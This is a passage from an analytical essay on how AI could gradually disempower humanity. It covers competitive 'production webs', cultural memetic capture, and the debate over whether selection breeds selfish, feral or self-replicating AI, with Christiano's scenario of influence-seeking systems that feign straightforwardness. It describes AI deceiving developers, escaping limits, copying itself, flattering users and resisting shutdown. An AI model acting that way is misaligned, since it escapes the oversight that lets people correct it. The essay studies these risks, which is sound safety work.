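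The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they start trading mainly with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. This "production web" can soon operate without supplies from any company outside it. One member develops an engineering version of the software that can upgrade the management version. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the staff at most of the companies. These firms switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.

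Meanwhile people get an abundance of cheap goods. The companies are therefore hard to sue, because competition law is based on harm to consumers. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and the facilities are too well defended to close. Production continues until it has used up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

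Critch then retells the story with different people and machines in each role. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate themselves, and regulators demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Countries that ask for less attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, trading programs get beyond human reach during their second year, after giving people free houses and cars. Every version ends the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure. This pressure works as a control loop that rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, including production by humans, whichever jobs are automated first.

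The retellings show what Critch means by robustness, but they are not evidence that real economies have it, since he wrote all the endings. The restaurant example doesn't help much either, because the friends who keep walking towards the restaurant all want to eat, whereas the production web has to reach an outcome that nobody wants. Competition would have to drive it there without a shared plan like the friends', and whether competition is strong enough is an empirical question. Critch says more work is needed to establish what level of competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry.

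His concept also covers cases without selection. Suppose two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked. A false alarm can destroy both, whether the retaliation is launched by software or by officers following standing orders. The outcome barely depends on who carries out the steps, but it doesn't require copying or competition for survival. In the production web, by contrast, individual choices matter so little because of selection among companies.

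The production web also involves misaligned AI systems, so it is not a pure case of selection. The companies' real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, tuned during the early boom to produce profitable business practices, and these objectives conflict with human survival. The example is therefore compatible with the view of Paul Christiano and Tom Davidson, who think that losing control would also require misaligned AI or people seeking power. Critch accepts that giving every agent strong preferences against human extinction would help, and regards reducing the competitive pressure as a complementary remedy.

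### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

A more systematic version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they also influence them simply because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
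3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one makes the others worse. Money can buy political influence, for instance, which can then bring in more money.
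6. If the systems drift together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and the change may be irreversible.

People easily overlook the influence they have from being needed, because no society has ever been without it. A government that lives on income tax has to keep most people working and reasonably willing to pay. Its soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If machines do the work, the fighting and the paperwork, the government can still hold elections, but it will have much less to lose by ignoring the results. This can happen without anyone breaking a law or any AI system disobeying its owner.

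The fifth claim extends the argument to all of society. If only the economy drifted, voters could regulate it, and if only politics drifted, people might still organise through churches, unions and newspapers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each system would lose the ability to correct the others, and at about the same time, because AI would be replacing people in all of them.

The drift could begin while AI is still working alongside people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. For example, a newspaper's reporters might let an assistant draft their stories, and the drafts might consistently reflect priorities other than those the reporters would have chosen. If the newspaper publishes more and costs less than its rivals, those priorities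 will spread. Selection here acts on the team, so the AI only has to be useful to somebody for this to happen.

People disagree about how well society works today. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* points out that the argument relies on existing systems being aligned enough to correct themselves, and that everything after the first claim must be reconsidered if they are not. If these systems are already failing people, the danger may be more advanced than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but AI may also be a smaller part of the cause.

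### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues discuss selection most explicitly in their argument about culture, where they treat beliefs, customs, stories and ideologies as variants that compete to spread. Many harmful variants have spread, but all of them needed living people to remember them and pass them on.

In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and better herds would appear. A famine followed. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* uses this episode to illustrate how cultural evolution limits very destructive beliefs. They can do terrible damage in one place, but they rarely last or spread far, because they ruin the people who would have passed them on.

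Culture depended on people at every stage, since only they could make it, choose between versions of it, and take it in. Beliefs that merely made people miserable could still spread, but this dependence kept culture from evolving with no regard to whether humans survived.

AI can now do all three. A language model can write an article, a ranking model can promote it, and a second language model can use it as material for another article. People can take part at any step but don't have to. When they don't, a variant's harm to people limits its spread less, as with the invented health scares, and how well it suits the models matters more.

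*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* argues that mass self-destruction is possible, but that successful variants would more probably persuade people to put their money and effort into spreading them through AI. Like a parasite, such a variant would do best if its host stayed productive. A commenter on the essay complained that writing about gradual disempowerment is often too abstract, and that the concrete mechanisms tend to be either unconvincing or already familiar. A reply suggested an idea so persuasive that everyone decides to upload their mind, leaving no biological humans. That example is concrete, but it depends on a technology that nobody has, and it begins with a choice that some people would call an improvement.

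Kulveit and colleagues' second concern about culture is that machines can produce and test variants much faster than people. This speed matters for two reasons. The first is that a faster search finds rarer variants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one rewording in a million makes a false claim almost irresistible. A thousand people who each try ten rewordings a week would take about two years, on average, to find one. Machines that try ten million a day would find about ten every day.

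Speed also leaves people less time to react. Societies defend themselves against many harmful ideas through libel laws, scepticism about advertisements and warnings to children about strangers. People develop these defences over years, by seeing how an idea affects those who believe it. If harmful ideas change within days, a defence may be out of date before most people have learned it. However, people can also use AI to detect and answer harmful ideas, so greater speed does not automatically favour those ideas.

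### Makers, choosers and conversation partners

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) names this loss of cultural influence and breaks it into three mechanisms. In memetic capture, AI gradually displaces the ways communities produce, select, pass on and contest their culture. Culture then stops responding mainly to human preferences, and people can no longer recognise that this has happened.

In the first mechanism, AI displaces human creators. It produces stories, images, music and analysis cheaply and adapts them to each reader, which leaves human artists with less income and a smaller audience. Sahoo cites a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, in which readers could not tell AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems higher. This suggests that AI can compete on quality in one genre, but it does not show that poets have lost their readers, because many readers care who wrote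 a poem.

The second displaces the people who choose what the public sees. Editors, librarians and programme directors once made many of these choices, and recommender systems now make a growing share of them. Sahoo gives the example of indigenous cultures. Models trained mostly on English-language material represent indigenous languages and oral traditions poorly, so these become less visible and harder to make a living from, though nobody has banned them. Sahoo's earlier paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), makes the more general claim that values that support human welfare vanish from view, without any censor, because they do badly under optimisation for engagement. Users still influence the ranking through their clicks, so human choice remains an input even where no human makes the final selection.

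The third displaces human conversation partners, and Sahoo considers it the most profound. People work out what they believe partly by talking to friends, teachers and opponents, who get bored, take offence or describe how the same idea turned out for them. These reactions connect culture to human experience. Someone who talks to an AI companion, therapist or debating partner instead gets replies shaped by training and commercial design.

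The three mechanisms can reinforce each other. Sahoo describes a loop in which AI systems write content, algorithms distribute it, people consume it, and developers train new systems on the result. Any bias in the original training data can grow with each cycle, and no one is required to check the content at any stage. Sahoo gives "Sydney", the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a small-scale example.

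Sahoo considers culture the most dangerous place to lose influence because the loss is hard to notice. People can tell when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting. But culture shapes what people want, so someone whose values have drifted may feel no loss. Complaints, boycotts and elections would then fail to correct the problem, because they depend on people being dissatisfied.

A lack of complaints cannot confirm this argument, because neither a captured population nor a contented one would complain. Nor is it enough to show that AI changes what people want, since every culture shapes its members' preferences, including through parents and schools. A better test, drawn from Sahoo's definition, is whether culture still changes in response to human preferences and experience. Researchers could check this by looking at what happens when a group objects. If a religious community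 or a parents' organisation wants different content and can get it, the system still responds to people, even if most users never ask for changes.

Sahoo also acknowledges that a community might knowingly choose more AI in its culture, and that governments would have to respect that choice while keeping a way to reverse it. A contented society that could still reverse that choice has not lost control, even if outsiders find its culture strange.

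Sahoo asserts that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies, but supports this with works from 2014, which predate most of the research on those questions. The paper's three mechanisms are therefore best read as hypotheses about where human influence could disappear.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, humans control a shrinking part of the economy and have less say over its direction, but may be richer than before. In absolute disempowerment, humans can no longer secure what they need, possibly including food and shelter. Bostrom drew a similar distinction in 2004 between types of mind that go extinct and types that survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up a steadily smaller fraction of the population.

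People can grow richer even as their share of the world's income shrinks. As an invented example, suppose they at first receive all of that income, and that their income then grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 20%. After twenty years they are 49% richer, and a survey of living standards would have shown steady progress throughout, but their share has fallen to about 4%.

The relative kind can turn into the absolute kind through prices. Land, energy and water are limited, and whoever has most of the income can outbid everyone else for them. If human income rises by 2% a year and the price of farmland by 15%, people will eventually be unable to afford the land that feeds them. Bostrom also doubted that a shrinking minority could protect its property indefinitely, since much more powerful competitors might rob it openly or influence governments to rewrite the law in their favour.

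A small share of income does not by itself mean loss of control. Legislators personally own very little of a national economy, yet they make the rules for all of it. People might also be numerous, prosperous and formally in charge while having no real influence over civilisation's direction, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes. The same paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. Evidence that the human share of income is falling would therefore support the first part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but would not show whether people could realistically regain influence.

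### Which steps need AI agents

Much of this argument does not depend on advanced technology. The table groups the steps by whether they need capable AI, AI agents, or neither. Capable AI means models that do a task about as well as a person for less money.

| Step | Who describes it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors that give up a costly value outgrow those that keep it | Bostrom, Alexander, Critch | Neither |
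| Countries relax their rules to attract companies | Critch | Neither |
| Ranking systems choose what most people see | Sahoo | Neither; simple prediction models are enough |
| Machines make culture more cheaply than people | Kulveit and colleagues, Sahoo | Capable AI |
| People talk to machines in place of each other | Sahoo | Capable AI |
| Content spreads from machine to machine | Kulveit and colleagues | Capable AI; agents would make it faster |
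| Firms and states stop needing most human workers | Kulveit and colleagues, Critch | Capable AI for single tasks, AI agents for whole jobs |
| Companies trade and build with no human staff | Critch | AI agents |
| Nobody can shut the companies down | Critch | AI agents if machines defend them; neither if too many people depend on them |

In Sahoo's definition of memetic capture, "AI agents" displace human communities, but a model that writes or ranks a song on request need not be an agent in the stricter sense. All three mechanisms could operate through systems that don't plan, so the cultural argument is closer to a case of selection alone than the production web is.

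The economic argument does need agents, because running a company involves planning, and a firm that had to wait for human instructions would still depend on people. This requirement was more speculative in 2021 than it is now, when AI agents can act together in large groups, as they did in OpenAI's 2026 evaluation. But the agents in the production web pursue production, and none of them has to have the goal of gaining power over people. They displace people because human managers are slow and because farmland and water have other uses.

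The versions also differ in why the companies become impossible to close. In the original story, their facilities are well defended. In the version where banks automate, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against both the companies and the people who rely on them to survive. No machine has to resist in that case, because people will resist losing their food and income.

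## The dispute over whether selection breeds dangerous agents

In the production web, selection among companies displaces people without any AI system having to want power. Other researchers worry that selection will produce AI systems that do want it. Animals avoid death because ancestors that didn't left fewer descendants. AI systems might acquire similar drives if some spread and others die out for similar reasons.

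The best-known argument for expecting AI to seek power is that power and survival help with almost any goal. That argument does not involve evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who wrote *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), thinks it rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. Natural selection, by contrast, is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Boudry is still a leading critic of the evolutionary argument, because he doubts that AI is evolving in the way that produces such creatures.

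### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Together, these premises suggest that the most influential AI agents will be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different tasks. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers modify old versions, imitate competitors, and reuse architectures and data even when they train a model from scratch. Some systems spread further than others because more people adopt them.

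This shows only that selection will occur. Hendrycks argues that it will outweigh developers' intentions because competition pushes companies to drop human checks. Companies would also replace detailed instructions with goals such as finding new ways to make money, and give their systems access to bank accounts. Once AI systems design their own successors, people have less influence over each new generation, and many generations could pass in the time that people need for one.

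Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it was stronger and more versatile but harder to understand. Large language models then had abilities their developers had not anticipated. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that AI systems are becoming more selfish, since AlphaZero had no more tendency than Deep Blue to keep itself running.

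Hendrycks supports the second premise mostly with examples from biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would lose out to one that made them kill rivals' cubs. The lions need not understand why this happens, and Hendrycks likewise calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. By this definition, a system that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless is often selfish.

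Selection favours altruism in some conditions, for example towards relatives or those who will help in return. Hendrycks doubts that such conditions will protect people. Selfish humans still depend on other humans to get things done, but advanced AI systems might eventually not depend on humans at all.

In one of Hendrycks's examples of how selfishness could spread, one agent is told never to break the law and another is told not to get caught. The second has all the first's options plus some illegal ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut earns $100,000 and carries a 10% risk of a $500,000 fine. The expected fine is $50,000, so the shortcut is profitable. If the fine is $2 million, the expected fine is $200,000 and the shortcut loses money. An agent that makes this calculation well will do at least as well as the law-abiding one, as long as customers don't avoid it for being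 willing to cheat. So whether the trait spreads depends partly on courts and customers, which Hendrycks leaves out of his comparison with lions.

### Cowen's demand for a model

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had offered no formal model. Cowen wrote in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on Marginal Revolution, that evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, and that one might reveal ways out of the problem.

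Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some people may want ruthless assistants, but most employers do not hire for ruthlessness. The second is that people can use the kinds of contract studied in principal-agent theory, the economics of motivating someone whose interests differ from one's own. If an AI did no useful work under such a contract, people might stop investing in it.

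Both assumptions are reasonable, but they hold only to the extent that people can judge what they are getting. Hendrycks expects that systems that only appear useful will also spread. If users reward an AI for answers that sound right, and the AI has more information than they do, they may reward a false answer they expect more than a true one that surprises them.

Formal models have since appeared, including Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI evolving together. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes an assumption close to Cowen's first. People control fitness, because they decide which systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow, but the programs determine what their descendants are like. People are then like a dog breeder who can choose any puppy in the litter but can't control which puppies are born.

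Human control of the selection target is not enough to make the outcome good, because humans also have to choose the right target. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares populations that adapt by selection alone, by selection plus inherited learning, and by letting agents generate and test several variants of themselves. When learning is effective enough, the populations that test variants adapt fastest, and testing more variants speeds them up further. But if the evaluator has set the wrong target, the extra testing only makes the agents reach the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving.

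### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich gave the fullest reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows.

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions apply whoever or whatever does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as life in the wild. But the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from the wild. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive ones or stopped them from reproducing. These dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and reproduce at different rates, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet the result is the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial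 selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it determines which traits selection favours.

They describe the difference more exactly using what the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls Darwinian spaces. Godfrey-Smith places a population along several dimensions instead of asking only whether it evolves by natural selection. The dimensions include how accurately its members copy themselves, whether small changes tend to have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on a member's own features rather than luck. Populations that score high on the relevant dimensions are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, while others meet the minimal conditions but are marginal cases. Most computer viruses, for instance, reproduce at different rates but do not mutate.

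Boudry and Friederich think AI development is far from a standard case of natural selection in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from each other, so lines of descent become tangled. They also redesign systems wholesale, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small steps. Most importantly, people with foresight guide which variants get made and which survive. The choice of survivors matters more, because even random variation can produce docile animals if the breeder keeps only the docile ones.

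They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion, since most of them choose their own mates. Current AI systems are domesticated because developers decide what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Developers will presumably try to eliminate systems that are deceitful or seek power.

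Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous, because their traits depend on what the breeder wants. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that breeding does not lead to selfishness by default.

A clever AI might understand how its developers judge it and hide its selfishness to survive. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For selection to produce it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever noticing and responding. They know of no compelling reason to expect that. A system could still become deceptive in some other way, with catastrophic results, but natural selection would not be the cause.

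They grant that selection would be dangerous if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. After many generations of this, they would expect systems that strive for dominance and resist being switched off. They add that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would weaken the case for inherited selfishness, but it would not restore human control, because people would no longer set the selection criteria.

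### Evolvable AI

Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026 that this feral state may be close. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution.

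The distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely matches the one between domestication and going feral. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. An engineer who has a computer generate a thousand prompts, keep the best and vary them again is a breeder. In an ecosystem scenario, success depends on whatever the environment happens to reward. In the digital world Tierra, for example, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites. Tierra ran safely inside a closed environment, but it shows that exploitation can arise among programs far too simple to plan it.

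That is one reason Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect danger before AI reaches human-level intelligence. Another is that the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI and people draw on the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert something that people need. On this view, the danger depends on whether a system is complex enough to keep evolving towards greater complexity, which could happen while it is still worse than people at most tasks.

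They also expect evolution to be faster in AI than in animals, because AI systems can pass on what they have learned and make improvements by design instead of relying on chance mutations. Bacteria sometimes acquire resistance by copying genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could similarly work out what code it needs to replicate, then find and incorporate it. Boudry and Friederich cite this kind of borrowing between lineages as a reason to think that AI evolution is less Darwinian. But borrowing could also make harmful traits spread faster, so a less Darwinian process is not necessarily safer.

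Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that breeding AI will stay safe. People have kept control of animals largely because animals have less cognitive ability, which is the trait developers select for in AI. Selecting cows for milk, by contrast, doesn't help them escape. Any imperfect control on reproduction also favours the variants that get around it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

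Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But he and Friederich had already noted that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how its developers trained it. They expected companies to build systems that have such a conception, because those systems are more powerful. Chess programs show that skill alone doesn't create a desire to escape, but we can infer little from them about systems that understand their own situation.

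Boudry and the three authors also disagree about how close current methods are to an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests it. Boudry points out that human-made tests, such as fixing software bugs, largely determine which agents leave descendants. He therefore considers the process breeding, however inventively the agents change their own code.

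### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026, PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism. "Domesticated, not feral" argued that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. Their *Reply to Boudry* appeared that July.

Its main point is that breeding can fail because developers can test only a system's visible behaviour (or "phenotype"). As systems become more complex, developers judge them this way and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses and its developers run 10,000 tests. The chance of passing every test is $(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, about 99%. If customers then use the model a billion times, they should expect about a thousand catastrophic failures. The developers could not have bred the flaw out, because they could not tell which models had it.

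Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing any genetics. He accepts that this carries some risk, and in *The Selfish Machine?* he and Friederich mention potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous. The comparison shows that breeders can succeed without understanding what they breed. It is less useful for judging how much damage one mistake can do, because a dangerous dog threatens only the people near it, while a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy.

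Even so, selection doesn't necessarily favour a flaw that testers miss. If the flaw has no effect on which models people keep, its covariance with fitness is zero and selection won't make it more common. It will spread by selection only if it comes with something people want. Müller and colleagues suggest such a link when they say that usefulness trades off against controllability. For example, an agent that never stops to ask permission may finish sooner. Whether buyers prefer such agents is an empirical question that testing for rare failures would not settle.

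Müller and colleagues also argue that a deceptive AI could gain leverage over people, use it to obtain the means of copying itself, and so start uncontrolled evolution. Boudry thinks this misdescribes language models. Moths whose markings deceive birds better leave more offspring, but in his view a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because its spread doesn't depend on deception. He argues that it has learned from human writing to produce lies when the context calls for them, just as it professes love in a romance.

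This is hard to reconcile with another of Boudry's arguments, that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If so, deception affects which models have successors, depending on whether the company notices it. A company that removes only the deception it detects may leave the rest in place. Boudry could reasonably answer that this is still breeding, but it is the kind of breeding Müller and colleagues warn about.

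Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. They acknowledge that this did not result from evolution, but say that it opens the way to an ecosystem. For such an ecosystem to develop, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and keep reproducing without people choosing among them. A commenter on Boudry's essay cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as proof that domestication has already failed. The agents escaped their limits, but they would have gone feral in Boudry's sense only if they had begun to reproduce outside human control.

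Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose, but he does not expect that to end the world. People have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and obedient AI systems could help hunt the feral ones. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions an exception, that our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AI would face stronger opposition because it would have to compete with obedient AI.

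A reader of Boudry's essay suggests another reason for hope. Feral dogs differ from wolves because they inherited traits that people had selected for, and they are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI systems that started out docile might likewise stay fairly docile after an escape. That docility could fade over generations, though, and Hendrycks expects AI generations to pass quickly.

The two sides disagree more sharply about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and would plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because it may include the collapse of society. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause deaths, as when countries suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused more often. But he is open to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible harms, and he supports a ban on releasing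 self-replicating agents. Both sides want people to keep control of how AI agents reproduce, though they disagree about how near the danger is.

### Whether a market of buyers is a breeder

The dispute depends largely on who counts as the breeder when thousands of companies and millions of customers choose among AI systems. In passages that Boudry quotes, the PNAS paper argues that this environment is more like an ecosystem than a breeding program. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers, so undesirable traits could return later.

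Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless decisions by individuals, often with no larger plan, and not from a central programme. He adds that because buyers want different things, AI is less likely to converge on one dangerous type. If a platform breeds AI to keep people scrolling, he argues, the harm comes from its owner's desire for profit, not blind evolution, as with tobacco companies that sell addictive cigarettes.

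Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's term for the case in between, "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals or plants without meaning to change the breed. Someone who keeps the best hens and eats the others may improve the stock over the years while thinking only about eggs. Darwin used such cases to lead readers from deliberate breeding to natural selection.

Like dog owners, AI buyers may each choose carefully, but few seem to consider how their combined purchases will shape the next generation of systems. Dogs diverged because some owners wanted hunters and others wanted companions. AI buyers also have different tasks in mind, but most of them want low prices and quick results. Systems with those traits will therefore spread, along with any other traits that tend to accompany them, whether or not buyers want them. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*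 (Rana and Singh, 2026) accordingly lists market performance and engagement among the selection pressures that regulators should assess.

Boudry and Friederich concede that competition can lead to outcomes that nobody intended, but deny that it must make technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed poor security, and the resulting costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich attribute such improvements to forces including customers' preferences, regulation and liability law.

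Boudry and Friederich also discuss two ways in which AI is different. It has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and even its designers don't fully understand how it works. They accept that AI is harder to make safe for both reasons, but see no reason why either should favour selfishness.

The aviation example works best where harm is visible and falls on the customer. Plane crashes visibly harm customers, and investigators can usually find out who was responsible. If an AI system pleases its buyer but slightly harms everyone else, customer choice won't select against it. Alexander's fish farmers could all foresee that their lake would be ruined and still had reason to disconnect their filters. A market is therefore a breeder in the sense that people choose what gets copied, but unless regulators or courts change what is profitable, it lacks the overall plan that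 makes breeding reassuring.

### Docile systems and unwanted outcomes

Even if Boudry is right and AI systems stay obedient, with no desire to survive or dominate, competition could still push people out of their roles. Kulveit and colleagues' argument for this doesn't depend on AI being selfish. Obedience could even speed up the displacement, because owners will hand over more work to systems that do as they are told.

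One of Hendrycks's own examples supports the same point. A company is more likely to switch off an AI system that is easy to switch off than one deeply embedded in its daily operations, so over time more of the embedded systems remain. Hendrycks calls this self-preserving behaviour, but the embedded system could be an accounting program that has never resisted being switched off. Such a program isn't selfish by Boudry and Friederich's stricter standard, because its own survival is not among its goals. Whether or not the system counts as selfish, the company finds it harder to reverse its decision to use it, which is the second of the three tests for loss of control.

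Domestication can also meet the first test, because it can produce traits that nobody aimed at. Boudry notes that current systems are cooperative to the point of sycophancy, and cites this as a sign that companies, regulators and consumers have bred them to be the opposite of selfish. But few customers would ask for a system that flatters them. If systems flatter because users reward agreeable answers, people have bred a fault into them through choices that each seemed sensible. The wrong answers in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market arose in a similar way.

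Even if Müller, Steels and Szathmáry turned out to be right, that would not prove the agentless case either. Selection would have created the dangerous agents, but the agents would then take control by deceiving people, escaping and competing for resources. The ban on releasing self-replicating agents might prevent that, but it would not affect a market in which a person orders and pays for every copy.

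## The view that misaligned AI or ambitious people are needed

Several researchers doubt that competition alone could disempower everyone, because obedient AI systems take orders from people, and it is not obvious why those people would order their own removal. They expect everyone to be disempowered mainly if AI systems serve their owners badly. If the systems serve their owners well, these researchers worry more that a few people will end up with nearly all the power.

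### Systems that pursue what is easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how AI could serve people badly. Trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't help Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants in the same way, because it can't quickly measure whether it has succeeded. Machine learning widens the gap between goals that are quick to measure and goals that aren't, because it can try far more strategies than people can.

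A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. Hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain would achieve both. Investors in ever more profitable companies might try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect. For a while, people can fix such problems by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually this work becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people give it to AI systems, which again pursue measurable goals.

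Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a while. A state that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily.

In the second half of the essay, society goes out "with a bang". Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would score well, because a good score is a way to gain influence. If developers then favour systems that seem straightforward, an influence-seeker's best strategy is to seem straightforward. Such systems might behave well until a war or a cyberattack left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

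Selection drives much of both outcomes Christiano describes, because training keeps whatever scores well. The "whimper" doesn't require an AI that seeks power, but it does require systems that raise their scores at people's expense. Christiano presents both outcomes as results of failing to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting AI to try to do what its users want.

### Why an aligned firm would ruin its owners

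Christiano made this argument in 2021, in comments on Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the post's "production web" scenario, automated companies gradually stop benefiting people. Christiano asked what an aligned company would do, at any step, that went against its shareholders' interests. He argued that it would automate, trade with other automated companies, produce as efficiently as they did and give the proceeds to its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. An aligned AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would explain the danger to the board.

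Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating a number close to 1 as exactly 1 is unsafe, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets the board regularly so that the board can correct its course. These meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells the system to carry on without them, perhaps after the system has warned that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach a deal.

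Christiano considers a system that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what it really wants a central example of misalignment. Another participant suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and competition explains why the company skips it. If it takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the system was badly misaligned to begin with. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but it also affects research priorities. Christiano would work on making AI easier to align, while Critch would have more researchers work on helping companies and countries strike bargains.

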